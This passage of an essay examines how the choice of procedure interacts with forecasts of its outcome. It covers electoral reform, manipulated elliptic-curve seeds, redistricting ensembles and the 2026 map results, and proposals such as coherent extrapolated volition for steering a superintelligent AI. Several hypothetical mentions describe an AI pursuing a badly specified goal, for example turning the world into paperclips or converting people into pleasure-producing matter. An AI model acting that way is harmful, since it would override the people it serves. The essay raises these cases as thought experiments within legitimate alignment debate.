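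Practical reasons can settle the choice of procedure when nobody can calculate an advantage. Around 1990 Estonian activists organised their own election to the Estonian Congress. The communist authorities opposed the election but did not prevent it. The activists had very little money and needed a simple way to count the votes. Local activists often belonged to several of the competing groups at once, so it would have been hard to say which group they wanted the rules to help. Taagepera advised giving each voter roughly the square root of the number of seats in the district, which meant three votes in a district with nine seats and two in a district with four. The activists adopted the idea, and voters accepted the results.

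In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly of 160 people to recommend an electoral system. Officials selected one man and one woman from each of the 79 districts, largely at random from the electoral roll, and added two Indigenous members. Serving politicians could not take part. The members spent most of a year studying electoral systems, holding public hearings and deliberating. By 123 votes to 31, they preferred the single transferable vote to a mixed system, in which voters elect some representatives in districts and others from party lists. They then voted by 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote to the province.

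The members had no seats of their own to win, but many must have supported a party, and they could see that small parties would gain from a more proportional system. If they had voted mainly for their parties' advantage, a majority of 146 to 7 would be hard to explain, because the province's two largest parties had opposite interests and many of their supporters must have been in the room. The assembly justified its choice by citing proportional results, local representation and a wider choice of candidates. These are also effects of an electoral system, but a person can want them without caring which party benefits. The members knew roughly which parties their choice would favour, but their reasons appear to have been neutral between parties.

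Two citizens' assemblies, neither with seats at stake, studied the same question and proposed different systems. British Columbia's assembly proposed the transferable vote. Ontario set up its own assembly on British Columbia's example, and it proposed a mixed system. Both proposals failed in referendums. In British Columbia 57% supported the transferable vote in 2005, but the government had set a threshold of 60%. In Ontario 63.1% rejected the mixed system in 2007.

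### How much principle can decide

The cases a statistical model gets wrong are not necessarily choices made on principle. Pilet and Bol's combined model misplaced about two in five parties, but some of these may have had bad information or divided leaders. The experiment on sharing earnings gives a clearer figure, although its participants were choosing how to divide money, not how to vote. Of those who already knew whether they had earned more or less than others, about 30% chose neither of the two extreme options that would have paid them most. They could predict the outcome perfectly, and the sums were modest. Some may have chosen by mistake, but the others gave up some money for a distribution they preferred.

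The value formula shows why this share should fall as stakes and predictability rise. Suppose a politician values proportionality for its own sake as much as three seats for her party. One electoral system is proportional. The other will give her party either *S* more seats than the first or *S* fewer, and she thinks the chance of a gain is *q*. Its expected gain is (2*q* − 1)*S* seats, and she will choose it if this is more than three.

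If *S* is 2, she follows her principle whatever the forecast. If *S* is 10, she abandons the proportional system once *q* exceeds 0.65, and if *S* is 30, once it exceeds 0.55. The effects of the stakes and the forecast multiply, so even large stakes have little influence while nobody can tell who will benefit, but when the stakes are large, a slightly better forecast can outweigh a sincere conviction.

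The cases mostly fit this pattern. Polish parties became better at manipulation as they gained experience, and Labour's enthusiasm for proportionality faded when it had a majority to protect. The Flemish Christian Democrats had a favourable projection, but they had reason to doubt it and already had most of what they wanted. The citizens of British Columbia had the smallest personal stakes and showed the clearest evidence of choosing for neutral reasons. But the cases differ in many other ways, and comparing them can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the forecast's quality, as an experiment could.

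Forecasts of seats do not explain why British Columbia's government set up a citizens' assembly on electoral reform. The Liberal Party had won 77 of the 79 seats in 2001, and a proportional system would clearly have cost it dozens of them. But it had promised reform in opposition, when the old system seemed to be working against it, after it lost the 1996 election despite winning more votes than the winning party. It could also keep its promise at limited risk, because it set the 60% referendum threshold that the assembly's proposal failed to reach.

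## Searching among procedures whose results can be computed

British Columbia's assembly compared two electoral systems at the end of its work, and Italy's parties compared one new law with the old one. Someone who can compute results with little effort can compare thousands of procedures. He can choose the outcome he wants, search for a respectable procedure that produces it, and recommend that procedure on its merits. People who inspect the procedure will find nothing wrong with it, because the bias lies in his rejection of the others.

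### How long the list has to be

Ann, who owned the shop with Ben, could use her private forecast only to accept or refuse the panel on offer. Suppose Ben now lets her write the panel's rules. She can define "regular customer" in three ways and choose among four panel sizes, five interview formats and five methods of voting, which gives 3 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 300 panels. Ben would think any of them fair. Ann is by far the weaker candidate, and each panel has only a 1% chance of picking her, but her consultant can tell her what every panel would decide.

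Let *N* be the number of procedures and *p* the chance that any one of them gives the wanted result. One procedure fails with chance 1 − *p*. If the results are independent, all of them fail with chance (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so at least one succeeds with chance

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each of 300 panels has a 1% chance of picking Ann, the chance that none will is about 5%, so about 95% of the time she can find one that will. Ben, looking at one ordinary panel, still thinks he is almost certain to win.

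When *p* is small, the search's chance of success depends almost entirely on *Np*, the expected number of procedures that give the wanted result. If *Np* is 1, the search succeeds about 63% of the time, and if it is 3, about 95%. Three million procedures with a one-in-a-million chance each are therefore as useful to a searcher as Ann's 300 panels.

Ann's panels would probably not be independent, because they draw on the same customers. Suppose the 300 panels fall into 30 groups of ten, and the panels in a group always decide alike. Ann then has only 30 independent tries, and her chance drops to 26%. If all 300 always agree, her chance is 1%, and having more panels doesn't help her. Dependence can also help her. If no two panels would ever both pick her, the chances add up, and 100 panels guarantee success. Electoral formulas are strongly dependent because they all start from the same votes.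 No proportional formula will give a majority to a party with 11% of the votes, however many formulas it tries.

### Constants that anyone can recompute

Cryptography comes close to the independent case. In elliptic-curve cryptography, two people who want to share a secret key start from the same public point on a curve, such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. Each combines the point with itself a secret number of times and sends the other the result. Each then combines the point they received with itself, using their own secret number again, and both arrive at the same point, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper would have to recover one of the secret numbers, and on a good curve nobody knows a practical way to do so. Some curves are weak, so standards bodies publish values for the prime, *a* and *b* that pass the known tests.

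In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) asked what a dishonest standard-setter could do if he secretly knew of a weakness that the public tests miss. Programmers often write constants in base 16, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and A to F. As a harmless stand-in for the weakness, the researchers counted a curve as "weak" if its digits spelled BADA55. They do not claim that anyone has rigged a real standard.

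Many users trust "verifiably random" curves. The standard-setter publishes a seed, an arbitrary string of digits, and anyone can put it through a hash function to get the output that determines the curve. The function scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from a chosen output. This stops the standard-setter from choosing the constant first, but he can still try one seed after another and claim that the one he publishes was the first to pass the tests. The researchers wanted a constant beginning BADA55EC, which turns up about once in 4.3 billion tries. Within seven hours, using 41 graphics cards, they found one on a curve that also passed the tests. The US standards institute NIST has never explained the seeds behind its own curves, and *Selmer-Inspired Elliptic Curve Generation* (2025) notes that the seeds still cause concern, although nobody is known to have broken the curves.

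Brainpool, a German consortium, responded to such doubts by taking its seeds from the digits of *e*, the base of natural logarithms, and counting upwards from them to the first curve that passed its tests. A dishonest standard-setter who cannot choose the seed has to search among procedures instead, and Bernstein and colleagues listed the points at which plausible procedures could differ.

| Point at which procedures differ | Options searched |
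|---|---|
| The starting number: 17 constants such as π, *e*, √2 and cos 1, and most of their reciprocals | almost 34 |
| Which digits of that number to use, and whether to round the last one | slightly over 3 |
| The hash function | 10 |
| The size and position of the counter that moves from one attempt to the next | 9 |
| The length of the input to the hash function | 6 |
| Whether computers store the input with its largest or smallest part first | 2 |
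| How the inputs for *a* and *b* relate to each other | 8 |

These multiply to roughly 900,000, close to the paper's figure of about 2²⁰, or just over a million. The researchers wanted BADA55 to appear somewhere in the 128 digits of *a*. It can start in 123 places, with a chance of one in 16⁶ at each, so a given procedure has about one chance in 136,000 of succeeding. A million procedures should therefore give about eight successes. One successful procedure starts from cos 1, uses the newest hash function at its longest setting, and gets the seed for *b* by flipping every bit of the seed for *a*. Each step can be given a plausible reason. For example, an older standard had already used sin 1, and flipping the bits avoids an embarrassing repetition that the researchers had found in Brainpool's constants.

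*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016), by some of the same researchers, gives the formula above and states that it assumes independence. This is reasonable here because a hash function produces unrelated outputs from even slightly different inputs, so two nearly identical procedures count as separate tries.

Microsoft researchers proposed removing the hash function and taking the smallest coefficient that passes the tests. This is harder to manipulate, but which coefficient is smallest still depends on the tests and the set of candidate curves. Bernstein and colleagues counted the choices that a standard-setter could easily defend.

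| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Security level, meaning how much work an attacker should need | 4 |
| Exact length of the prime, given that level | 8 |
| Form of the prime, since some forms make arithmetic faster | 8 |
| Whether the prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4 | 2 |
| Whether "smallest" follows ordinary counting order or successive powers of a fixed number | 2 |
| Form of the curve's equation, with a limit on its cofactor (the number of points on the curve divided by that number's largest prime factor) | 24 |
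| How strictly to test the twist, a companion curve that careless software can be tricked into using | 3 |
| Whether to fix the prime and then search for the coefficient, or the reverse | 2 |
| Whether the curve must have fewer points than the prime, or more | 2 |

The product is 294,912. If one curve in 100,000 has the secret weakness, *Np* is about 2.9, and the standard-setter again has about a 95% chance of finding a weak curve that he can defend.

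The list shrinks if users insist on the fastest curve that meets the security requirements, because anyone can check a claim about speed. The researchers estimate that fewer than 80 primes and 12 sets of security criteria would remain, leaving under 960 curves. The same weakness then has less than a 1% chance of appearing among them, although a weakness shared by one curve in a hundred would almost certainly appear. Bernstein designed the best-known fast curve, so he has an interest in this criterion, but readers can check the counts. The researchers know of no proposal that reduces the options to a single curve.

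People who look at one such procedure reportedly notice only a few places where it could have been different, and find it inconceivable that there could be a million alternatives. *ECCFROG522PP* (2026) presents a new curve derived from a fixed public seed and a short list of rules, and argues that fixing the process in advance reduces the trust people must place in the publisher. A reviewer can confirm that the curve follows from the rules, but will find it much harder to confirm that the publisher wrote the rules before seeing the curve.

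### Computer-drawn maps and the seats they predict

American states elect members of the House of Representatives from single-member districts, and they normally redraw the boundaries after each ten-year census. The map affects how many seats each party wins, and a mapmaker knows how every neighbourhood voted last time. He can "pack" the other party's supporters into a few districts that they win by huge margins, or "crack" them across several districts where they fall short. He can move a boundary, recount the old votes, and keep the change if it helps his party, so he doesn't need a list of maps that happens to include a favourable one.

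Researchers measure the effect with a map ensemble, a large collection of maps that a computer draws without party data. The maps follow the state's rules, such as equal population, connected districts and reasonably compact shapes. Researchers then recount the votes of a past election on every map to see how many seats each party would usually win. *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts* (2025) reports that 30.7% of simulated Iowa maps had at least one Democratic seat. The other 69.3% gave Republicans all four seats, so such a map would be ordinary in Iowa.

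Republican legislators in North Carolina told their mapmaker to draw a 2016 map that would produce ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones, according to Midpage's *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), a summary of the case that followed. The map was to do this even if the state's voters split evenly between the parties, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *Rucho v. Common Cause*. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan described two ensembles of maps that experts had put in evidence. All 3,000 maps in one ensemble and more than 99% of the 24,518 maps in the other would have elected at least one more Democrat than the state's map did.

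The Supreme Court did not dispute that the legislators had sought a partisan advantage. It held, by five votes to four, that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering because the Constitution contains no workable standard for how much advantage is too much. The majority also said that "accurately predicting electoral outcomes is not simple" and that judges should not rest constitutional rulings on forecasts of how a map will perform.

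### Forecasts and results in 2026

In 2025 President Trump urged Republican states to redraw their maps without waiting for the next census. Texas went first, with a map meant to give the party five more seats. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025), which compares every state's map with an ensemble of simulated maps, estimates that the previous Texas map already gave Republicans about two more favourable seats than the simulated maps did. Other states followed Texas, and a Supreme Court ruling that weakened the Voting Rights Act opened more districts to redrawing. In June 2026 ABC News declared the contest over maps settled in *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026).

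Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* lists the gains Republicans hoped for in each state. The results below come from ABC News' *Who won the redistricting war?* (2026) and NPR's *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses* (2026), which cover the count up to 5 November.

| State | Democratic seats Republicans hoped to take | Seats they took |
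|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | 1 |
| Florida | 4 | 0, with one race undecided |
| Ohio | 2 | 0 |
| Alabama | 1 | 0 |
| North Carolina | 1 | 0 |
| Tennessee | 1 | 1 |
| Louisiana | 1 | Runoff to come |

The forecasts failed because they assumed that people would vote much as they had in 2024. Trump would have won more than 54% of that year's vote in all but one of the new districts. But NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) reports that Democrats won the 2026 House vote by 56% to 42%. Trump had won the 2024 national vote by about 1.5 points, so this was a swing of roughly 15 points, enough on average to flip any district he had carried by less than that. North Carolina's 1st district, which he would have carried by nearly 12 points, stayed Democratic. Tennessee's 9th, which he would have carried by 21, went Republican by about one point.

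The map expected to win a party the most seats can also lose it the most if votes swing. Suppose a party has 55% of the vote in a state with ten districts. If it has 55% in each, it wins all ten. If it has 61% in seven districts and 41% in three, it wins seven. If its vote then falls by seven points everywhere, it wins nothing under the first map and still wins seven seats under the second. The first map makes sense only for a party that is sure its forecast is accurate to within five points. Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, reports that by the morning of the election the Cook Political Report rated nine of the districts redrawn to favour Republicans as toss-ups or leaning Democratic, and Republicans lost all nine. That forecast was good, but the mapmakers had needed one months earlier.

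CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* calls the Texas redistricting a dummymander, a gerrymander that ends up helping the other party, because Republicans won no more seats than they had held before. Republicans had hoped for 30 of the state's 38 seats and won 24, according to CBS News' *Challenges may lie ahead for Republicans after redistricting in Texas backfires*. But comparing seats before and after the election mixes the effect of the map with the effect of the swing. Applying the 2026 votes to the old map is a better test. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, estimates that Republicans won several more House seats than they would have under the 2024 maps, with gains in Texas and Florida and a doubtful result in North Carolina. Hunt (2026), in *Republican gerrymandering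 worked pretty well in Texas and Florida*, thinks the new maps in North Carolina and Ohio may have cost the party seats. So the selection of maps probably helped Republicans overall, but by much less than the 15 seats they had hoped for.

A cryptographer who has chosen a procedure knows exactly which curve it will produce, because the procedure needs no further input. Someone drawing an electoral map knows exactly what results it would have produced with past votes, but can only estimate future votes.

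### Detecting a selected procedure

An examiner can test for selection by listing the defensible procedures, computing what each would have decided, and counting how many favour the same side at least as much as the chosen one does. If half of them do, the choice is unremarkable, but if only one in a thousand does, either the choice was a great coincidence or somebody searched for it. The mathematician Moon Duchin, writing after the *Rucho* decision, identifies this "extreme outlier approach" as the standard that Kagan defended.

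The examiner may need fewer computations than the selector. To find a one-in-a-million result by trial, a selector has to compute about a million procedures. An examiner who draws 3,000 procedures at random and finds no match can conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand procedures give such a result. This follows from the same formula, with *Np* equal to 3.

She also has to decide which procedures belong on the list. The two North Carolina ensembles gave somewhat different figures. Such figures differ partly because each program applies the rules in its own way. The majority in *Rucho* called a baseline built from a state's own criteria "indeterminate and arbitrary", and an examiner with a grudge could search for an ensemble that makes a map look extreme. Kagan answered that judges would use the state's criteria and not their own idea of fairness. Her answer is persuasive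 for North Carolina, where both ensembles showed the map to be extreme. It would be weaker if one ensemble placed a map in the rarest 1% and another in the rarest 20%.

The votes used for the comparison matter too. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) tests New Hampshire's state senate map on several past elections. Republicans won a large majority of seats when they narrowly won the statewide vote, and they kept their majority when Democrats narrowly won it. The map made little difference in landslides, so an examiner who looked only at those would have missed the bias. She compares all the maps on the same past votes, so she does not have to predict the next election. This answers part of the Court's objection about prediction, although the 2026 results show that an advantage on one set of votes may not last.

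This test works only if the examiner knows what the selector wanted and can recognise it. Party seats are easy to count, and both sides have the old votes. But if the selector wanted a curve with a secret weakness, the public can run all the procedures and still learn nothing, because only someone who knows the weakness can see that the chosen procedure was one of the few that produce a weak curve. So the test can't show whether the unexplained NIST seeds were chosen for this purpose. An examiner who guesses the target afterwards can also fool herself, since any long string of digits contains some odd pattern. Bernstein and colleagues published two curves containing BADA55 partly to assure readers that they had chosen the string beforehand.

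Someone also has to check that the procedure produces the published results. The researchers discovered that Brainpool's published procedure does not generate most of Brainpool's published curves. They found no earlier mention of the discrepancy, although the standard had been out for ten years and anyone with the right software could have noticed it.

An observer who predicts outcomes less accurately than the selector has weaker evidence that the selector chose a procedure for its result. Suppose that exactly three of Ann's 300 possible panels would pick her, and she proposes one of those. If Ben can also predict every panel, he sees that only 1% favour her and becomes suspicious. If his model identifies those three but wrongly predicts that one in ten of the others would pick her too, he counts about 33 panels that favour her, or 11%, and her proposing one of them could easily be chance.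 If his model is no better than guessing, about half the panels seem to favour Ann, and her proposal looks no more suspicious than any other.

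## Reflection procedures and how far their conclusions depend on their design

A dishonest standard-setter can search for a procedure that yields the curve he wants, and Clara could do something similar with her year of reflection on farm animals. If an AI could predict where each version of the year would lead her, she could vary the reading list and the people she talks to until one gave the answer she already liked. She would gain nothing from the search if every sensible version led to the same answer. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed reflection procedures for all of humanity, but disagree about how much the details would affect the conclusions.

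### Extrapolating what everyone would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, when its builders may be wrong about what is good. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred would choose B if he knew this, and Yudkowsky calls this hypothetical choice Fred's volition.

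The proposal extends the idea to everyone alive. The AI models people's minds and estimates what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It then acts on the wishes these improved people share. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to read, it should stop safely instead of guessing.

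Yudkowsky calls the starting design an "initial dynamic". Its main purpose is to work out what design humanity would want in its place, and it may then rewrite or replace itself. The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right the first time, but they still have to choose where the process starts.

### Why rivals might accept the design in advance

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting design. He imagines that al-Qaeda has programmers clever and cautious enough to build such an AI, and asks what advice he would give them and what they would give him. It would be useless for him to tell them to build in his values, or for them to tell him to build in the Qur'an. But each side can tell the other to distrust its present opinions, to extrapolate them, and to include the whole world. Each side would want the other to follow this advice,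 so each has a reason to follow it too.

Yudkowsky treats selfish individuals similarly. A man who thinks he should own the world may offer advice, but Yudkowsky will delete the man's name from it before reading it, so the man can recommend only general policies. This works much like Rawls's veil, but it doesn't hide the conclusion each policy would lead to.

Yudkowsky's hypothetical al-Qaeda programmers know that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would ask him to extrapolate people far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam, as they expect everyone would. Yudkowsky allows that everyone might end up an atheist. The two sides could still agree to the extrapolation because each expects to win, just as several racehorse owners will pay for one race. If both sides believed an accurate forecast of the result, at least one of them would lose that reason to agree.

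He does not know whether two equally careful projects would have anything to fight over. He thinks both teams would probably admit that they do not know either, and "as long as we didn't know, we could agree not to care". This is close to Buchanan and Tullock's argument, and it holds only while the teams do not know. He also argues that programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger say than anyone else. That reason could still hold once the outcome was predictable, because someone who accepts it could keep to the design after learning that she would dislike the result.

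Yudkowsky also discouraged forecasts, though his aim was to keep people from being distracted from technical work. On a mailing list, he required members to donate $10 to his institute for permission to argue for 48 hours about what the procedure would conclude, or $1,000 for permanent permission.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article that Yudkowsky edited, compares the proposal to a dispute about the mass of the electron. One physicist thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and another thinks a million times smaller. Neither will let the other program his figure into an AI, and neither wants a figure halfway between. They can still agree to build an AI that weighs the evidence and draws its own conclusion. The article adds that agreeing is easier before the AI has produced an answer.

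The physicists have a further reason to agree, because each thinks the evidence will lead to the true mass. The one who turns out to be wrong then has a reason to change his mind. A person whose values lose has the same reason only if she regards the procedure's conclusion as authoritative, and not if she accepted the procedure merely as a fair way to settle a quarrel.

In another of the article's examples, Alice wants the AI to extrapolate her volition but not Bob's. She needs support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, but she can't show them that her extrapolated wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. While the results are unknown, including everyone is the obvious option to agree on. But if a forecast showed that Alice, Carol and Dennis would want much the same things, the three of them would have a reason to leave Bob and Evelyn out.

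### Looking at the result before it takes effect

A design might go wrong in ways its programmers did not foresee, so checking its conclusion before acting on it would be prudent. Yudkowsky thinks this check is dangerous too. Much of the United States in 2000 would horrify an American from 1800, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky argues that any future, however good, would contain something that horrifies people today. If they could veto that future, they might block changes that wiser people would welcome.

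Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no, so he can switch the AI off but cannot steer it. Yudkowsky left open whether a safe design would need one. The Arbital article imagines ancient Greeks facing the same choice. If they look, the lack of glorious deaths in combat may appal them. If they virtuously refuse to look, an unnoticed mistake may turn their world into paperclips, the stock example of disaster from a badly chosen goal. The article suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if he says no, so that he can't tell the programmers why.

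A single yes or no gives the judge little influence over the conclusion, but his influence would grow with repeated refusals. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries at a design and would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen, which he calls gerrymandering. If a judge secretly wants a conclusion that each design has an independent one-in-sixteen chance of reaching, he has about an 18% chance of getting it within three tries and about a 64% chance within sixteen.

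Yudkowsky recognizes that looking at the outcome can also end the agreement. A Last Judge protects people from a faulty design, but to do so must see the conclusion that the others accepted without seeing. If al-Qaeda's programmers needed a Last Judge, Yudkowsky would advise them to set up many safeguards, because he would not want them to discover that everyone ends up an atheist. He would rather they kept imagining Islam triumphant, so they would not be tempted to meddle.

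The Arbital article proposes a way to check the result with less temptation. The AI would first extrapolate everyone, then extrapolate the project's contributors separately and give them only a yes-or-no vote on the first result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without those parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that version too, the AI would shut down. Before each vote, the AI would try to make the voters' reasons neutral by deleting from their minds any thought that a refusal might bring them something better. They should judge only whether the result is intolerable, not whether another design would suit them more.

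### Other proposals

The AI researcher Paul Christiano published a more mathematical proposal in 2012. It is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, describing to an AI how to find the right goal instead of stating the goal. Christiano specifies a model of a human mind and imagines giving the modelled person enormous computing power and as much time as she needs. She eventually writes down a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. Nobody has to run the reflection, because the AI can act on its best estimate of what she would write.

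Christiano was trying to state a goal precisely, not to reconcile people who disagree. Other people have reason to accept his procedure if they trust the modelled person to consult them or to care about what they want. They can have that trust even if they know the result, but a forecast of the result could also destroy it.

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describe a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take its time to think and argue about what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. People who disagree can accept this because they may be mistaken now and can go on arguing later. They need to doubt their present views, but they can accept the plan even if they foresee who will win the argument. Still, a group that could get its way today and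 foresaw losing the debate would have a reason to refuse to wait.

Bostrom compares several criteria for an AI to follow in *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI could follow Yudkowsky's procedure, or it could use its superior judgement to find out what is morally right and do that. The second criterion appeals to anyone who thinks there is a moral truth, but Bostrom worries that morality might demand something terrible for humans. If the best possible world contained only pleasure, for example, the AI might convert everything, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. He therefore considers a milder criterion, under which the AI does whichever morally permissible action people's extrapolated volition prefers. He compares the criteria partly by guessing what each might conclude, as would anyone else who had such a guess.

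### One person and several conclusions

Clara can test the effect of design on her own. Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which supplies the options, and a strategy, which is how the person uses them. His favourite environment is a comfortable place to think, with a superintelligent adviser that tries to be neutral about values. It also has virtual reality in which copies of the person live through different histories. One copy might read the philosopher Derek Parfit before discovering the online forum LessWrong, and another might read him afterwards. At the end, the person, or a copy she trusts, gives the adviser a precise statement of her values.

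A person's reflection strategy can be conservative, guarding the convictions she already has, or open-minded, learning as much as possible before she forms any. Gloor thinks no point between the two extremes is best for everyone. Someone who is completely open-minded has to become more conservative eventually, or the reflection will never end.

He lists decisions that she would have to make about the set-up, and each could affect where she ends up:

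- If she reflects alone, loneliness and boredom may distort her thinking. If she brings friends, she may adopt their values out of sympathy.
- She may enhance her mind or emotions, but she has to decide whether to trust the person she becomes.
- People normally compete for status when they argue. Without competition they may think more honestly, or they may adopt values that would never move them in ordinary life.
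- If the outside world is on pause, nothing is urgent, and she may be less likely to devote herself to fighting poverty or factory farming.
- The order in which she meets arguments can matter, and so can the adviser's wording.

Clara might give less to animals after a year of reading in a quiet house than after a year that began with a month of work in a slaughterhouse. She could defend the first plan as calmer and the second as better informed.

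Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if small differences in the reflection procedure, or repeated runs of the same one, would lead her confidently to very different values. He doesn't think it is a mistake to accept this risk knowingly. But he asks why someone who feels qualified to choose the set-up should not feel equally qualified to form moral convictions now. She may well have better intuitions about cruelty to animals than about how to order a series of virtual lives.

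In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if she would value it after an ideal process of reflection. He argues that nobody can forever aim to approximate the self she would become in ideal conditions. She has to "actively create" herself, often in the here and now. He accepts that a person can make mistakes about how to get what she already values, and that she can choose to treat a process's conclusions as authoritative. But he doubts that any process has this authority over her unless she gives it.

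His argument supports a stronger conclusion if nothing outside Clara's own attitudes makes one answer right for her, several reasonable designs lead her to different answers, and she has only her present attitudes to guide her choice of design. In that case, she chooses her values when she chooses a design, even if she doesn't know which values they will be. While she can't predict the conclusions, she is like Ana agreeing to a fair toss. Once she can, she may be deciding how much to give to animals while calling it a decision about how to think.

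### Whether good reflection converges

This worry would disappear if good reflection led everyone to the same conclusions. It might, for several reasons. Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts, which better information could resolve. For example, people may disagree about whether euthanasia should be legal because they predict different consequences. Some disagreement comes from errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Bostrom suggests that philosophy progresses slowly because human brains are badly suited to it, in which case a superintelligence might settle questions that people have argued over for centuries.

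Yudkowsky adds that hostile wishes tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis have opposing wishes, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other. This would favour kindness when everyone's wishes are combined, though it doesn't show that each hostile person would come to agree.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that convergence will go far enough. People today agree about health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any goal. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfied desires both want medicine. With advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have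 few desires left. The second would see little value in that state.

Reflection has been compared to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be near each other, but a slight difference in direction will separate them widely after a hundred miles. On this view, people agree as much as they do partly because they haven't reflected much. But the comparison gives a reason to expect divergence only if the directions people take are partly arbitrary. If facts and good arguments pull everyone the same way, more reflection could bring together people who started with very different views.

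The essay therefore considers two cases. If there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but they may find that truth so alien that they refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there is no such truth, nothing obvious guides them to the same end point. Two people might both become utilitarians who want as much pleasure as possible and still disagree about which experiences are most pleasurable and which physical structures produce them. They would also have to decide how much to trust intuition against simple theories and how far reflection may take them from their starting views, which are design choices like those on Gloor's list.

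Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is more likely to come from trade between groups that still disagree than from general agreement. Two groups might divide the galaxies, for example, with one building a pleasant version of ordinary human life in the Milky Way and the other pursuing as much happiness as possible elsewhere. MacAskill helped promote the long reflection, so his doubts carry some weight, but he has no experiment to support them because nobody has run any of these procedures. The citizens' assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario are a small example of divergence, since they studied the same question and recommended different electoral systems. But they had different members in different provinces, so their design may not be the cause.

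### When a design is worth fighting over

A forecast gives people a reason to prefer one design over another only if the designs lead to different conclusions. If every design leads to the same conclusion, that conclusion adds the same amount to each design's total in the value formula, so learning it can't change anyone's ranking of the designs.

Suppose Clara needs the consent of her brother David, who cares less than she does about animals. They are considering the quiet year and the year that starts in a slaughterhouse, and if they can't agree on either, 10% of the money will go to animals. They then receive a reliable forecast of the share that would go to animals after each year. If it is 40% for both, neither has a reason to fight over which year to choose. If it is 25% for the quiet year and 55% for the other, David will argue for the quiet year and Clara for the one that starts in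 a slaughterhouse.

David might still object when both years lead to 40%, because he can refuse to reflect and keep the default of 10%. When different designs lead to the same conclusion, people no longer need to argue about how to reflect, but they may still disagree about whether to, because they can reject even a conclusion that every design reaches. In April 2026 the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasted two attitudes to the far future. Some people want it to keep recognisably human values and would find a future run by AI empty, even if the AI had reflected a great deal. Others think a great future must be radically different from humanity today. The first group would have little reason to use a procedure once they knew it led to the future they reject.

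Searching among designs would also be pointless if they all reached the same conclusions, just as a choice of 300 panels would not help Ann if they all decided alike. Clara's designs would probably agree to some extent, because each starts with Clara and her present character.

The conclusion of a reflection procedure for all of humanity can depend on the procedure's design even if each person's own conclusions don't. Suppose 60% of living people would prefer one future after any reasonable reflection, and 40% another, but the 40% own most of the world's wealth. Counting people equally favours the first future, and weighting them by wealth favours the second. A commenter on the Arbital article points out that people could also argue for counting the dead, future generations, or every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, and doubts that any of these is an obvious option for everyone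 to agree on. The disagreement about which future to choose then becomes a disagreement about whom to include.

The default, meaning what happens if the participants fail to agree, can matter as much as who takes part. Bostrom proposed that someone unsure which ethical theory is right could imagine the theories as delegates bargaining in a parliament, with a randomly chosen delegate becoming dictator if they fail. The Arbital article borrows this model for combining the extrapolated wishes of different people, and an addition from 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with a serious objection. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else that is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If each of the others would create heaven for everyone, the random draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. The other 99% would then give up almost the whole future in exchange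 for a promise not to create hell. If nothing happened when bargaining failed, the default would be worth 0 and the 1% would have no such threat.

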